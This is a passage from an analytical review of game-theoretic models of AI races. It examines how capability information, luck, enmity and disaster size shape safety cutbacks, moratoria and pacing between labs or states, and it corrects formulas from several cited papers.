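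At high μ the order reverses. With μ = 10 and private information, a team takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5, so the winner cuts safety only if both teams are below 1.5. The probability of that is 0.15², or about 2 percent. With public information, the leader cuts safety whenever its lead is under 0.5, and the teams are that close almost 10 percent of the time.

Adding teams widens the difference in risk between private and public information. With five teams, all of them are weak enough to take risks in only 0.24 percent of races, but the best two are within 0.5 of each other in 23 percent of races. The risk is 0.04 percent when information is private and 11.7 percent when it is public.

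For two teams and μ of at least 1 + *e*, the 2013 formulas reduce to

$$\text{private: }\frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2},\qquad \text{public: }\frac{e}{\mu}-\frac{e^2}{3\mu^2},$$

so public information is the riskier of the two when

$$\mu>\frac{(1+e)^2+e^2}{3e}.$$

At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold for μ is 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition with (1 + *e*)³ in place of (1 + *e*)², as does their August 2023 draft. The cube would put the threshold at 2.42, but the table shows that public information is already riskier at μ = 2. The correct condition has the square and applies only where μ is at least 1 + *e*. If enmity is above about 0.62, the order changes at a μ below 1 + *e*, where the private formula has a different form.

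The figures for public information are again for the safest equilibrium. In the least safe one, the example's 41.7 percent rises to 66.7 percent, which is worse than with private information. Publishing capabilities therefore helps in this example only if the leader trusts the second team to be careful.

The claim that risk is lowest when teams know no capabilities depends on capabilities being evenly spread. Suppose instead that capabilities have a heavy tail, so that a team's capability exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*/0.2)⁻². With two teams and enmity 1, the risk is then 87.5 percent if no team knows any capability and 79.3 percent if all are public. Public information lowers the risk because one team is often far ahead, and a leader that knows this can take many more precautions without losing its lead, when it would otherwise take as few as the other teams.

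Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when these are higher. They expect to have little influence over what teams know, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for agreements.

### When the best score can lose

So far the team with the highest score has always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that rule for a race between two states. If the states' scores are $k_i$ and $k_j$, state *i* wins with probability

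$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}.$$

This is a logistic contest function, and *m* is its decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each team is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 rule. A team that leads by 0.1 in score wins 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20.

In a logistic contest, only the difference between the teams' scores matters, whereas Polborn's contest depends on their ratio. The choice affects what a modeller finds, because a 0.1 lead gives the same advantage in a logistic contest whether the scores are near 1 or near 10, but a much smaller advantage near 10 than near 1 in a ratio contest.

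Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when nobody knows which ideas will work and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. It then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive and therefore less careful. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which made losing worse, so the example cannot separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity.

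To solve the game with public capabilities, weigh a small cut in safety as before. If a team wins with probability *P*, a cut of ε raises that probability by ε*mP*(1 − *P*). Winning instead of losing is worth $s_i-(1-e)s_j$, and the cut costs ε*P* in the races the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives, for each team,

$$m(1-P_i)\bigl[s_i-(1-e)s_j\bigr]=1.$$

Two equally capable teams each win half the time, so both choose *s* = 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1. In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions. When luck also affects who wins, they take some, and with enough luck they choose full safety. Only the product of enmity and decisiveness matters here, so halving either has the same effect.

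For a lead of Δ, let *r* be the leader's odds of winning. As long as neither team reaches full safety, the two conditions combine into

$$\ln r+\frac{r-1/r}{2-e}=m\Delta,\qquad s_{\text{leader}}=\frac{1+r+(1-e)(1+1/r)}{me(2-e)}.$$

The second team's safety is given by the same expression with *r* and 1/*r* swapped. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this scenario has one pure-strategy equilibrium for every positive *m*, and that it approaches the safest 2013 equilibrium as *m* grows. They compute the equilibrium by simulation, but a modeller can solve the first equation for *r* in a spreadsheet.

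With enmity 1, the equations give these disaster risks.

| Decisiveness *m* | Teams level | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 22% |
| 5 | 60% | 55% | 42% |
| 10 | 80% | 71% | 51% |
| 20 | 90% | 76% | 50% |
| No luck | 100% | 70% | 40% |

Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, but a team with a clear lead is safer in a race without luck than in one with a little luck. At *m* = 20 and a lead of 0.3, the second team has a safety level of 0.06 and still wins 18 percent of the time, though it would never win without luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, where risk with public information rises steeply as *m* increases, then declines slightly once *m* passes 20.

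When no capabilities are known, luck works in the same way as a wider capability range, because both make close finishes rarer. The equilibrium formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues works out to

$$s=\frac{\mu}{2e\left[1-\dfrac{2}{m\mu}\ln\dfrac{2}{1+\exp(-m\mu)}\right]},$$

again with a maximum of 1. For enmity 1 and μ = 1, the risk is zero until *m* reaches about 2.4. It is then 31 percent at *m* = 5 and 42 percent at *m* = 10, and approaches the 50 percent of the 2013 model. A conclusion that two such teams are bound to gamble with safety therefore assumes that research is fairly predictable.

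### What a team learns from its rival's position

Learning a rival's capability can make a team more or less careful. In the table above, at *m* = 5, two teams that discover they are level run a 60 percent risk, while teams that discover a gap of 0.6 run a 42 percent risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that revealing capabilities makes states that are far apart compete less, while states that are close cut corners to get ahead. This information matters more when the race is more decisive. At *m* = 3, the risk is 33 percent for level teams and 22 percent for teams 0.6 apart. Without luck, the risks are 100 and 40 percent.

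They give historical examples. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind the Soviet Union, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that could build a bomb know how far behind they are and do not try.

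In the fourth example, a rival's position is hidden. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein expressed regret about the atomic bomb, saying he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

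These cases fit the argument, but they mostly show whether a state joined a race or how much it built, and provide little evidence of how much safety it gave up. Fear of sanctions could also explain why states stay out of a nuclear race, whatever they know about their position in it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' most cited departure from the 2013 report is their finding on which effect is stronger on average. In their main figure, with enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is riskier than private when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. At that enmity and μ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent in both cases, so the difference in the figure comes from luck alone. Their explanation is that evenly matched rivals quickly become careful as luck increases, whereas a team that doesn't know its rival's capability changes its behaviour more slowly.

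The switch at *m* = 6 appears to result from an error in their formula for private information. When μ is almost zero, both teams have the same capability and know it, so being told about capabilities makes no difference and the formulas for all three scenarios should agree. With enmity 1 and *m* = 4, the formulas for no information and for public information both give a safety level of 0.5, but the one for private information gives 0.35. This is not an equilibrium, because if both teams are at 0.35, one of them can raise its safety to 0.42 and increase its expected payoff from 0.175 to 0.181.

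The private formula calculates a team's chance of winning from capabilities, but the contest depends on scores. Stronger teams turn about half of their advantage into safety, so the teams' scores are closer together than their capabilities. Luck therefore decides more races than the formula predicts, and teams have more reason to be careful. The error disappears as *m* grows without limit, because only the order of the scores then matters.

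The next table compares the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues with a numerical solution of the private-information game itself, which they do not report. The table uses the same enmity and capability range as their figure.

| Decisiveness *m* | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved numerically | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 40% | about 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | about 42% | 52% |
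| No luck | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

With the published formula, public information is slightly safer than private information at *m* = 5 and riskier at *m* = 10, which matches the switch the paper reports. With the numerical solution, private information is safer at both values, by about 10 percentage points, so the example does not show that luck makes public information safer, as it was meant to.

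In an online summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is an information hazard only when a race is highly decisive, and that otherwise it is better to reveal capabilities than to keep them private. The corrected figures do not support this policy advice as a general rule. The 2013 formulas provide a better argument for revealing capabilities, which they support when the capability range is narrow and enmity is below 1, provided that the teams settle on the safest equilibrium.

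Other parts of their analysis do not depend on the faulty formula. The no-information scenario is still the safest of the three in the table, and risk still rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why leading AI labs publish results about capabilities and still invest in safety, which is hard to explain with the 2013 model. If progress is uncertain enough, even labs that know they are level gain too little from cutting corners to justify the danger. The condition *s* = 2/(*em*) confirms this reasoning, although it does not show whether actual labs have a low *m*.

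Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too much on any single model, including theirs, and to check its assumptions against real races.

### When the loser's safety also counts

Luck matters more if a losing team can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that technology races often involve a series of tests, each with its own danger. They therefore average the two teams' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

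With no information, this multiplies the equilibrium safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), before the cap of 1 applies. For enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44 and *m* = 10, lowering γ from 1, where only the winner counts, to 0.5 reduces safety from 0.89 to 0.49 and raises the risk from 11 to 51 percent. Removing luck altogether raises the risk less, to 20 percent.

Safety falls because a team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions more than nitrogen oxides because they keep more of the benefit of cutting sulphur. But a weak team that expects to lose now has a reason to be careful, though only if enmity is below 1, because it then also values a rival's safe victory, which its own carelessness could spoil. The largest risks then come from moderately strong teams, which are also more likely to win.

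In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues with public information, risk rises steadily as the loser's share of responsibility grows. They conclude that if losers can cause disasters, governments should focus more on the most capable developers and less on those lagging behind, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

### Decisiveness in a race against time

Gan also uses a logistic contest, but labs compete on arrival dates instead of scores. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), where κ is what he calls contest sensitivity. In his baseline κ is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

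| Contest | Computing power in research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk by 26 percentage points. Making it twice as decisive adds only six, because the labs again reach the limit on research. If most of the danger is already present at a moderate κ, policies that weaken the advantage of a head start are worth more than you would guess from the small difference between the last two rows. One such policy would be to make it easy for customers to switch to a later model, since Gan gives switching as a reason why arriving first may not settle who leads.

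These results agree with the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager only in direction. The two measures of decisiveness have different units and reward different behaviour. In Gan's baseline, a lab that moved its entire 5 percent safety share into research would arrive about half a month earlier. By his contest formula, its chance of beating two level rivals would rise from 33.3 to 34.2 percent. In the score model at *m* = 6, a team that went from full safety to none would multiply its odds of winning by about 400. Gan's labs endanger the world mainly by shifting computing power to research from serving customers, rather than from safety.

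### Knowing a rival's position and having its findings

In the public-information scenarios, teams learn how far their rivals have got but not how they got there. For example, a lab that announces a test score reveals its position without changing the gap between labs, whereas publishing its training method would help rivals catch up.

If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, labs in Gan's model slow to the pace of a common limit, both because no lab can get ahead and because the hazard externality disappears when all the labs work from a shared frontier. With three labs, one lab's research moves the shared frontier a third as far as it would move a frontier of its own. That reduces the time it saves and the danger it adds by the same proportion, so the lab weighs the full danger of going faster against the full benefit.

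The slowdown seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which a narrower gap makes the leader less careful. If sharing made two teams exactly equal in that model, and luck played no part, neither would take any precautions. But a team that cuts safety in the 2013 model keeps the whole advantage, even if everyone knows the same methods. In Gan's ideal case, rivals immediately get anything a lab gains by hurrying, so hurrying gives it no advantage. Publication therefore stops a race for findings, but it would not stop labs with the same findings from skipping tests to release a product first.

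Gan names three ways real publication falls short of the ideal. First, a lab that publishes four months late can have a head start of up to four months. At Gan's value of κ, that multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.35 and raises its chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals from 33 to 40 percent. Second, labs may keep some research to themselves, which gives them a private reason to speed up again. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, whom his model leaves out.

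Something would also have to make labs publish all their findings. His result describes what labs would do if every finding were public. It doesn't explain why a lab would publish a finding that could put it ahead, and he doesn't claim that labs would do so without enforcement. Monitoring how much computing power labs use for safety doesn't have the same effect as full publication, because it makes no finding public and leaves the reward for speed unchanged.

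A leader can instead share knowledge selectively. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The pact gives the laggard a reason to stay out of the dangerous part of the race without giving it the knowledge to compete there. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of technological dominance are high, whether it prevents a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

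Besides knowing a rival's position or methods, a lab may have evidence about the danger itself. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) studies two labs that each have a private warning system and must decide whether to share their findings with each other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. The labs may also set too high a risk threshold for acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. None of the three information scenarios includes this problem, because every team in them knows exactly how much risk of disaster comes with each safety level.

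## Testing whether racing is the only equilibrium

Many people who favour building advanced AI quickly say they would gladly stop if their rivals did, but their rivals won't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as an example and disputes this reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. If AI development has this structure, racing is the only equilibrium, and calls for restraint are pointless unless someone can enforce them.

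Critics complain that race models assume racing is the only equilibrium. The complaint fits *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), in which each state's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. This payoff has no term for a disaster, so adding a unit of capability makes a state one unit better off whatever its rival does, and racing is its best choice even if ψ is zero. By this payoff alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, because with a smaller ψ both states gain when both race.

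The complaint does not fit the 2013 model, whose teams all keep full safety when they know no capabilities and μ is high enough.

### How the size of the disaster changes the game

Suppose two states can each halt work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work) or race to build it. Safe superintelligence is worth 1 to the state that has it and 0 to its rival. If both halt, each keeps the status quo, worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The winner's system has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, in which each state loses *C*.

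| What happens | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races alone | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| The state halts while its rival races | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 |

When *C* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival halts (0.70 versus 0.50) or races (0.275 versus −0.15), yet both states would prefer both halting to both racing. When *C* is 3, the game is a trust dilemma with two equilibria, because a state does best to halt if it expects its rival to halt and to race if it expects its rival to race. The game changes from one type to the other at *C* = 2.33, where racing alone is worth as much to a state as the status quo.

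In this example, no disaster is bad enough to make a state halt while its rival races, because joining the race does not add to the 15 percent risk and gives the state an even chance of winning. But a larger disaster does lower how sure a state must be that its rival will halt for halting to be its better choice. The threshold is 81 percent at *C* = 3 and 27 percent at *C* = 10.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the claim that racing is best whatever the rival does. They argue that racing raises several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its advocates think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Modelling the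 last argument requires a game with more than one round, because in the table neither state can react to the other's choice.

### A moratorium between a frontrunner and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues add a capability gap and luck to this kind of game, using the same logistic contest as Emery-Xu and colleagues. If a frontrunner and a laggard make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

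$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta/\sigma)},$$

where Δ is its lead and σ is the inverse of decisiveness, so a higher σ means more luck. Racing lowers a state's safety level from 1 to 0.85 and adds 0.15 to its score. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

Let *p* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, so *p* is *P* for the frontrunner and 1 − *P* for the laggard. Racing against a rival that pauses wins the state some extra races, each worth *W*. In every race it wins, however, it now has a 15 percent chance of losing 1 + *C*. It therefore prefers to pause if

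$$C\ge\frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.15}{\sigma}\right)\right)(1-p)-1.$$

If its rival races, it prefers to pause only if

$$C\ge\frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(\exp\!\left(\frac{0.15}{\sigma}\right)-1\right)(1-p)-1.$$

The next table gives the lowest *C* at which each side pauses when *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, which Roussel and colleagues call the case of informed enemies.

| Lead | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
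|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.3 | any | 3.93 | any | 17.79 |

With a lead of 0.1, the frontrunner wins 73 percent of the time if both teams make the same choice. If *C* is 2, the frontrunner would join a mutual pause but the laggard would break it, so both race. If *C* is between 2.79 and 4.31, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria. Above 4.31, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause as well, so a moratorium is the only equilibrium and needs no treaty.

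At a lead of 0.3 the frontrunner always pauses, but the laggard races unless *C* is at least 3.93. The laggard has little to lose, like a weak team in the 2013 model. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". It is less dangerous than a mutual race because the laggard wins only 18 percent of the time, so the risk of disaster is 2.7 percent instead of 15 percent.

More luck and a smaller winner's advantage make a moratorium easier. For level states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. Lowering *W* to 0.7 instead, for example by sharing the prize, lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91.

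Under this model's "moratorium", one of the two states still gets superintelligence, without any risk, because their chances of winning add up to 1 even when both pause. A real halt would leave both with the status quo, and a state that dislikes the status quo has more reason to break the halt. In the first example, if the status quo were worth nothing, *C* would have to exceed 5.67 instead of 2.33 for both states to keep pausing.

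### What happens when states can cheat a little

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues also work for a continuous choice of safety. Full safety on both sides is then an equilibrium only if neither state gains from a small cut, which requires

$$C\ge\frac{W(1-p)}{\sigma}-1$$

for each of them. For level states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold rises from 1.59 to 4. At *C* = 3, a mutual pause is stable if the only alternative is a safety level of 0.85. If the states can choose any level, they end up at 0.8, which is more dangerous than what the model calls racing.

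At *C* = 5, by contrast, finer choices help. With two levels, a mutual race is an equilibrium, because a state that jumps from 0.85 to full safety cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. With a continuous choice, a state gains by raising its safety from 0.85 to 0.88. Its rival then gains by raising its safety too, and the two can reach full safety step by step without trusting each other.

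Level states that can choose any safety level therefore never face a trust dilemma in this model. They have one equilibrium, with a safety level of 2σ(1 + *C*)/*W* up to a maximum of 1. The trust dilemma comes from restricting states to two safety levels. Roussel and colleagues attribute it partly to letting a disaster be worse than losing to a rival, but the 2013 model already allows that whenever enmity is below 1, and their payoffs are equivalent to an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*).

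Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This is good evidence of growing concern, but we can't use it to determine whether *C* is nearer 1.59 or 4. The model also measures *C* relative to the benefit of winning, which governments may have come to value more over the same years.

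### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the case for a race between the United States and China should expect the race to be disastrous. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

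The first danger is war. If a project could give one side an advantage that defeats its rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has a reason to attack data centres before the project is complete. Better security does not solve this problem, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the research may see force as its only option.

They also think a decisive advantage requires capabilities to improve faster than rivals can respond, which leaves little time to develop ways to control the system. Finally, whoever controlled a system that could overpower foreign armies would have a similar advantage over courts, legislatures and voters at home.

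The threat of war matters most for the structure of the game. If a state that races alone invites an attack, racing may not pay even against a rival that holds back. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe a trust dilemma in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player.)

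With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect", because mutual cooperation is so much better than a mutual race. But the threshold also depends on the payoff to a state that races while its rival cooperates. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, mutual cooperation would still be better than a mutual race by the same amount, but a state would need to think there was at least a 50 percent chance that its rival would cooperate.

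Another of their examples requires even more confidence that the rival will hold back. The United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risk of war, and including it would lower that figure. Still, it shows how much the demands on verification depend on the payoffs.

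Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. They also think inspectors could distinguish such a project from most civilian AI, so a treaty would not have to expose a state's other military secrets. They acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

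They rely too heavily on rationality when they suggest that two states could establish trust just by showing each other that they are rational. In a trust dilemma, a rational state will still race if it expects its rival to, so each state needs evidence of what the other expects and intends.

The argument also treats each state as a single actor. A leader who expected to control the system might welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger to the country. Roussel and colleagues list a similar limitation of their model, in which no government has to think about the next election. They credit *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026) with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model that includes states' beliefs about costs and when AGI will arrive.

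### When two firms can watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Several AI executives proposed in 2026 that firms pace, which in the model means advancing together at speed *g*.

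A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which endless racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate. If firms' choices depend only on their current positions, three cases follow.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing; no permanent pacing |
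| λ between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; always racing is not an equilibrium |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms level with the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of starting profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But if a firm slightly ahead slows down while its rival races, and both race once the rival has caught up, the leader gets only 0.340. It therefore keeps racing against a rival that always races, although both firms would be better off pacing. The same trust dilemma arises even when firms can see and respond to each other's moves.

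Pacing is possible above the lower cutoff because each firm can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. Below the cutoff, this threat doesn't deter either firm because racing is worth more than pacing.

When risk is above the upper cutoff, a firm cannot credibly promise to race in every situation, because it would do better to slow down when ahead, even if its rival never did. The leader alone determines the danger, so it can avoid the hazard by slowing to speed *g* for a while, although it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α.

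Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, the firm can race unseen during the delay before deployment and keep the lead it gains. With the numbers above and a constant hazard past the threshold, the formulas show that the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is at most 0.20 units of time at a hazard of 0.7, or 0.61 at 0.9. They can sustain it with any delay if the hazard is at least 1, but not even without a delay if it is below 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who report on internal models could shorten the delay.

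However, joint racing remains an equilibrium even at high risk in the version with hidden capabilities. For that version, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test that does not require firms' threats to be credible. If two firms are level and one is committed to racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, so it races too.

### Where *Racing to Ruin* agrees and disagrees

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from further development. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Each firm knows this, so either can end the race by stopping first.

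This confirms that racing need not go on forever, but the firms may stop very late. In one example, profits depend partly on a contest for market share, and risk grows with the technology. With the plotted parameters, the chance of disaster before the firms stop is 78 percent in an equilibrium where the contest is moderately sensitive, compared with 22 percent if the firms split the market equally whatever they do.

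Endless racing can again be an equilibrium if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In their main numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, whereas disaster would arrive after one unit on average.

Doubt about whether the rival is rational can do more harm. Suppose each firm may be a type that never stops, and news takes two units of time to arrive on average. If each firm has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, every equilibrium is an endless race. If the chance is between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. If it is 50 percent, the probability that two rational firms never stop is at most 4 percent.

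Faster news does not always help when firms doubt that their rivals are rational. If there is an 8 percent chance that a rival is rational, an immediate stop is possible when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With somewhat faster news, a firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped, so every equilibrium is a race. Stopping becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 units. The advice to reveal internal progress, which follows from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, therefore depends on firms trusting one another to be rational.

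The two papers also give different answers about high risk if danger continues after firms stop. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the technology that already exists keeps producing risk forever. A firm then stops when the growth rate of its profits is no higher than

$$\frac{\text{growth of the hazard}}{\text{discount rate}+\text{hazard}}.$$

With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard that grows by 0.1 per unit of time, this limit is 0.5 when the hazard is 0.1 but only 0.1 when the hazard is 0.9. A firm whose profits grow at a rate of 0.3 would therefore stop at the lower hazard and continue at the higher one, where it has little future left to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger also continues during a pause, but safety research eventually removes it. High risk discourages racing in that model because a pause gives the firms a safe future to protect.

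### More than two players

Fudenberg and Koh argue in a footnote that the upper limit on racing in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms if they see every stop immediately. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and that the last firm still racing will prefer to stop. Neither of their papers shows whether three or more firms could sustain pacing under the same conditions as two when news is slow, rivals may be irrational, or firms can pause and resume.

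Roussel and colleagues also leave larger groups to future work, but they expect a moratorium to be harder with more states. Their formulas support this if several equally capable states enter the same logistic contest. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the lowest *C* at which a pause by all states is stable rises from 1.59 with two states to 2.45 with three and 3.14 with five.

In the first example, where a halt leaves everyone with the status quo, the threshold for *C* stays at 2.33 however many states there are, because adding states doesn't change what a state gains by racing alone. But the trust problem gets worse with more states. At *C* = 3, a state with one rival must be 81 percent sure that the rival will halt. If rivals decide independently, a state must be 90 percent sure of each of two rivals, or 95 percent sure of each of four.

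*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to larger groups, but each company's unsafe choices raise only its own risk of a setback. The design therefore cannot show whether many players would hold back to avoid a shared disaster.

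## Comparing the predictions with experiments and company conduct

Researchers have tested the race models' predictions by having volunteers, and later language models, play a simplified race for points. The predictions can also be compared with AI companies' policies, releases and pauses.

### The game behind the experiments

The experiments are based on the game of safe and unsafe development in *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three co-authors. In each round, an unsafe team moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. In the main version, the setback does not harm its rivals.

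Han and his co-authors simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate their best response, and look at which behaviour spreads. Suppose *s* is 1.5, the final prize far outweighs the income from each round, and always playing unsafe brings a setback with probability *p*. The model averages payoffs per round, so a prize won in two thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much. Two unsafe teams that share the prize each get 1.5(1 − *p*)/2 of it, while two safe teams each get 1/2. Both teams therefore earn more when both play safe if *p* is above 33 percent.

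For safety to spread by imitation, though, it has to earn more when rivals are as likely to be unsafe as safe. A safe team then averages a quarter of the prize. An unsafe team gets the whole prize half the time and shares it otherwise, which comes to 1.125(1 − *p*). Safety earns more only if *p* is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the players would be better off if all were safe, but they drift toward all being unsafe. Han and his co-authors call this range the dilemma zone and report that it widens with more teams. Extending the same comparison to *N* teams gives an upper limit of

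$$1-\frac{1}{sN\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right)},$$

which is 88 percent for three teams, 94 percent for five and 98 percent for ten. One unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

This supports the claim that more teams lower safety, even without a shared disaster. But a team in this version can only always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safe and then copy its rival, so the game can show whether safe behavior persists but not how much safety declines.

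If the prize is so distant that income from each round matters more than winning it, safe play usually spreads without regulation. If setbacks are also unlikely, players would earn more on average by taking more risks, and Han and his co-authors would encourage them to do so.

### People in a two-company race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the game as an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant, and both could see all earlier choices, earnings, risks and positions.

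A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

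A winner, or either player in a tie, could then lose all their points from the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds they had played unsafe times a maximum, *p*, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The expected payoffs over a race of average length are as follows.

| Player's strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
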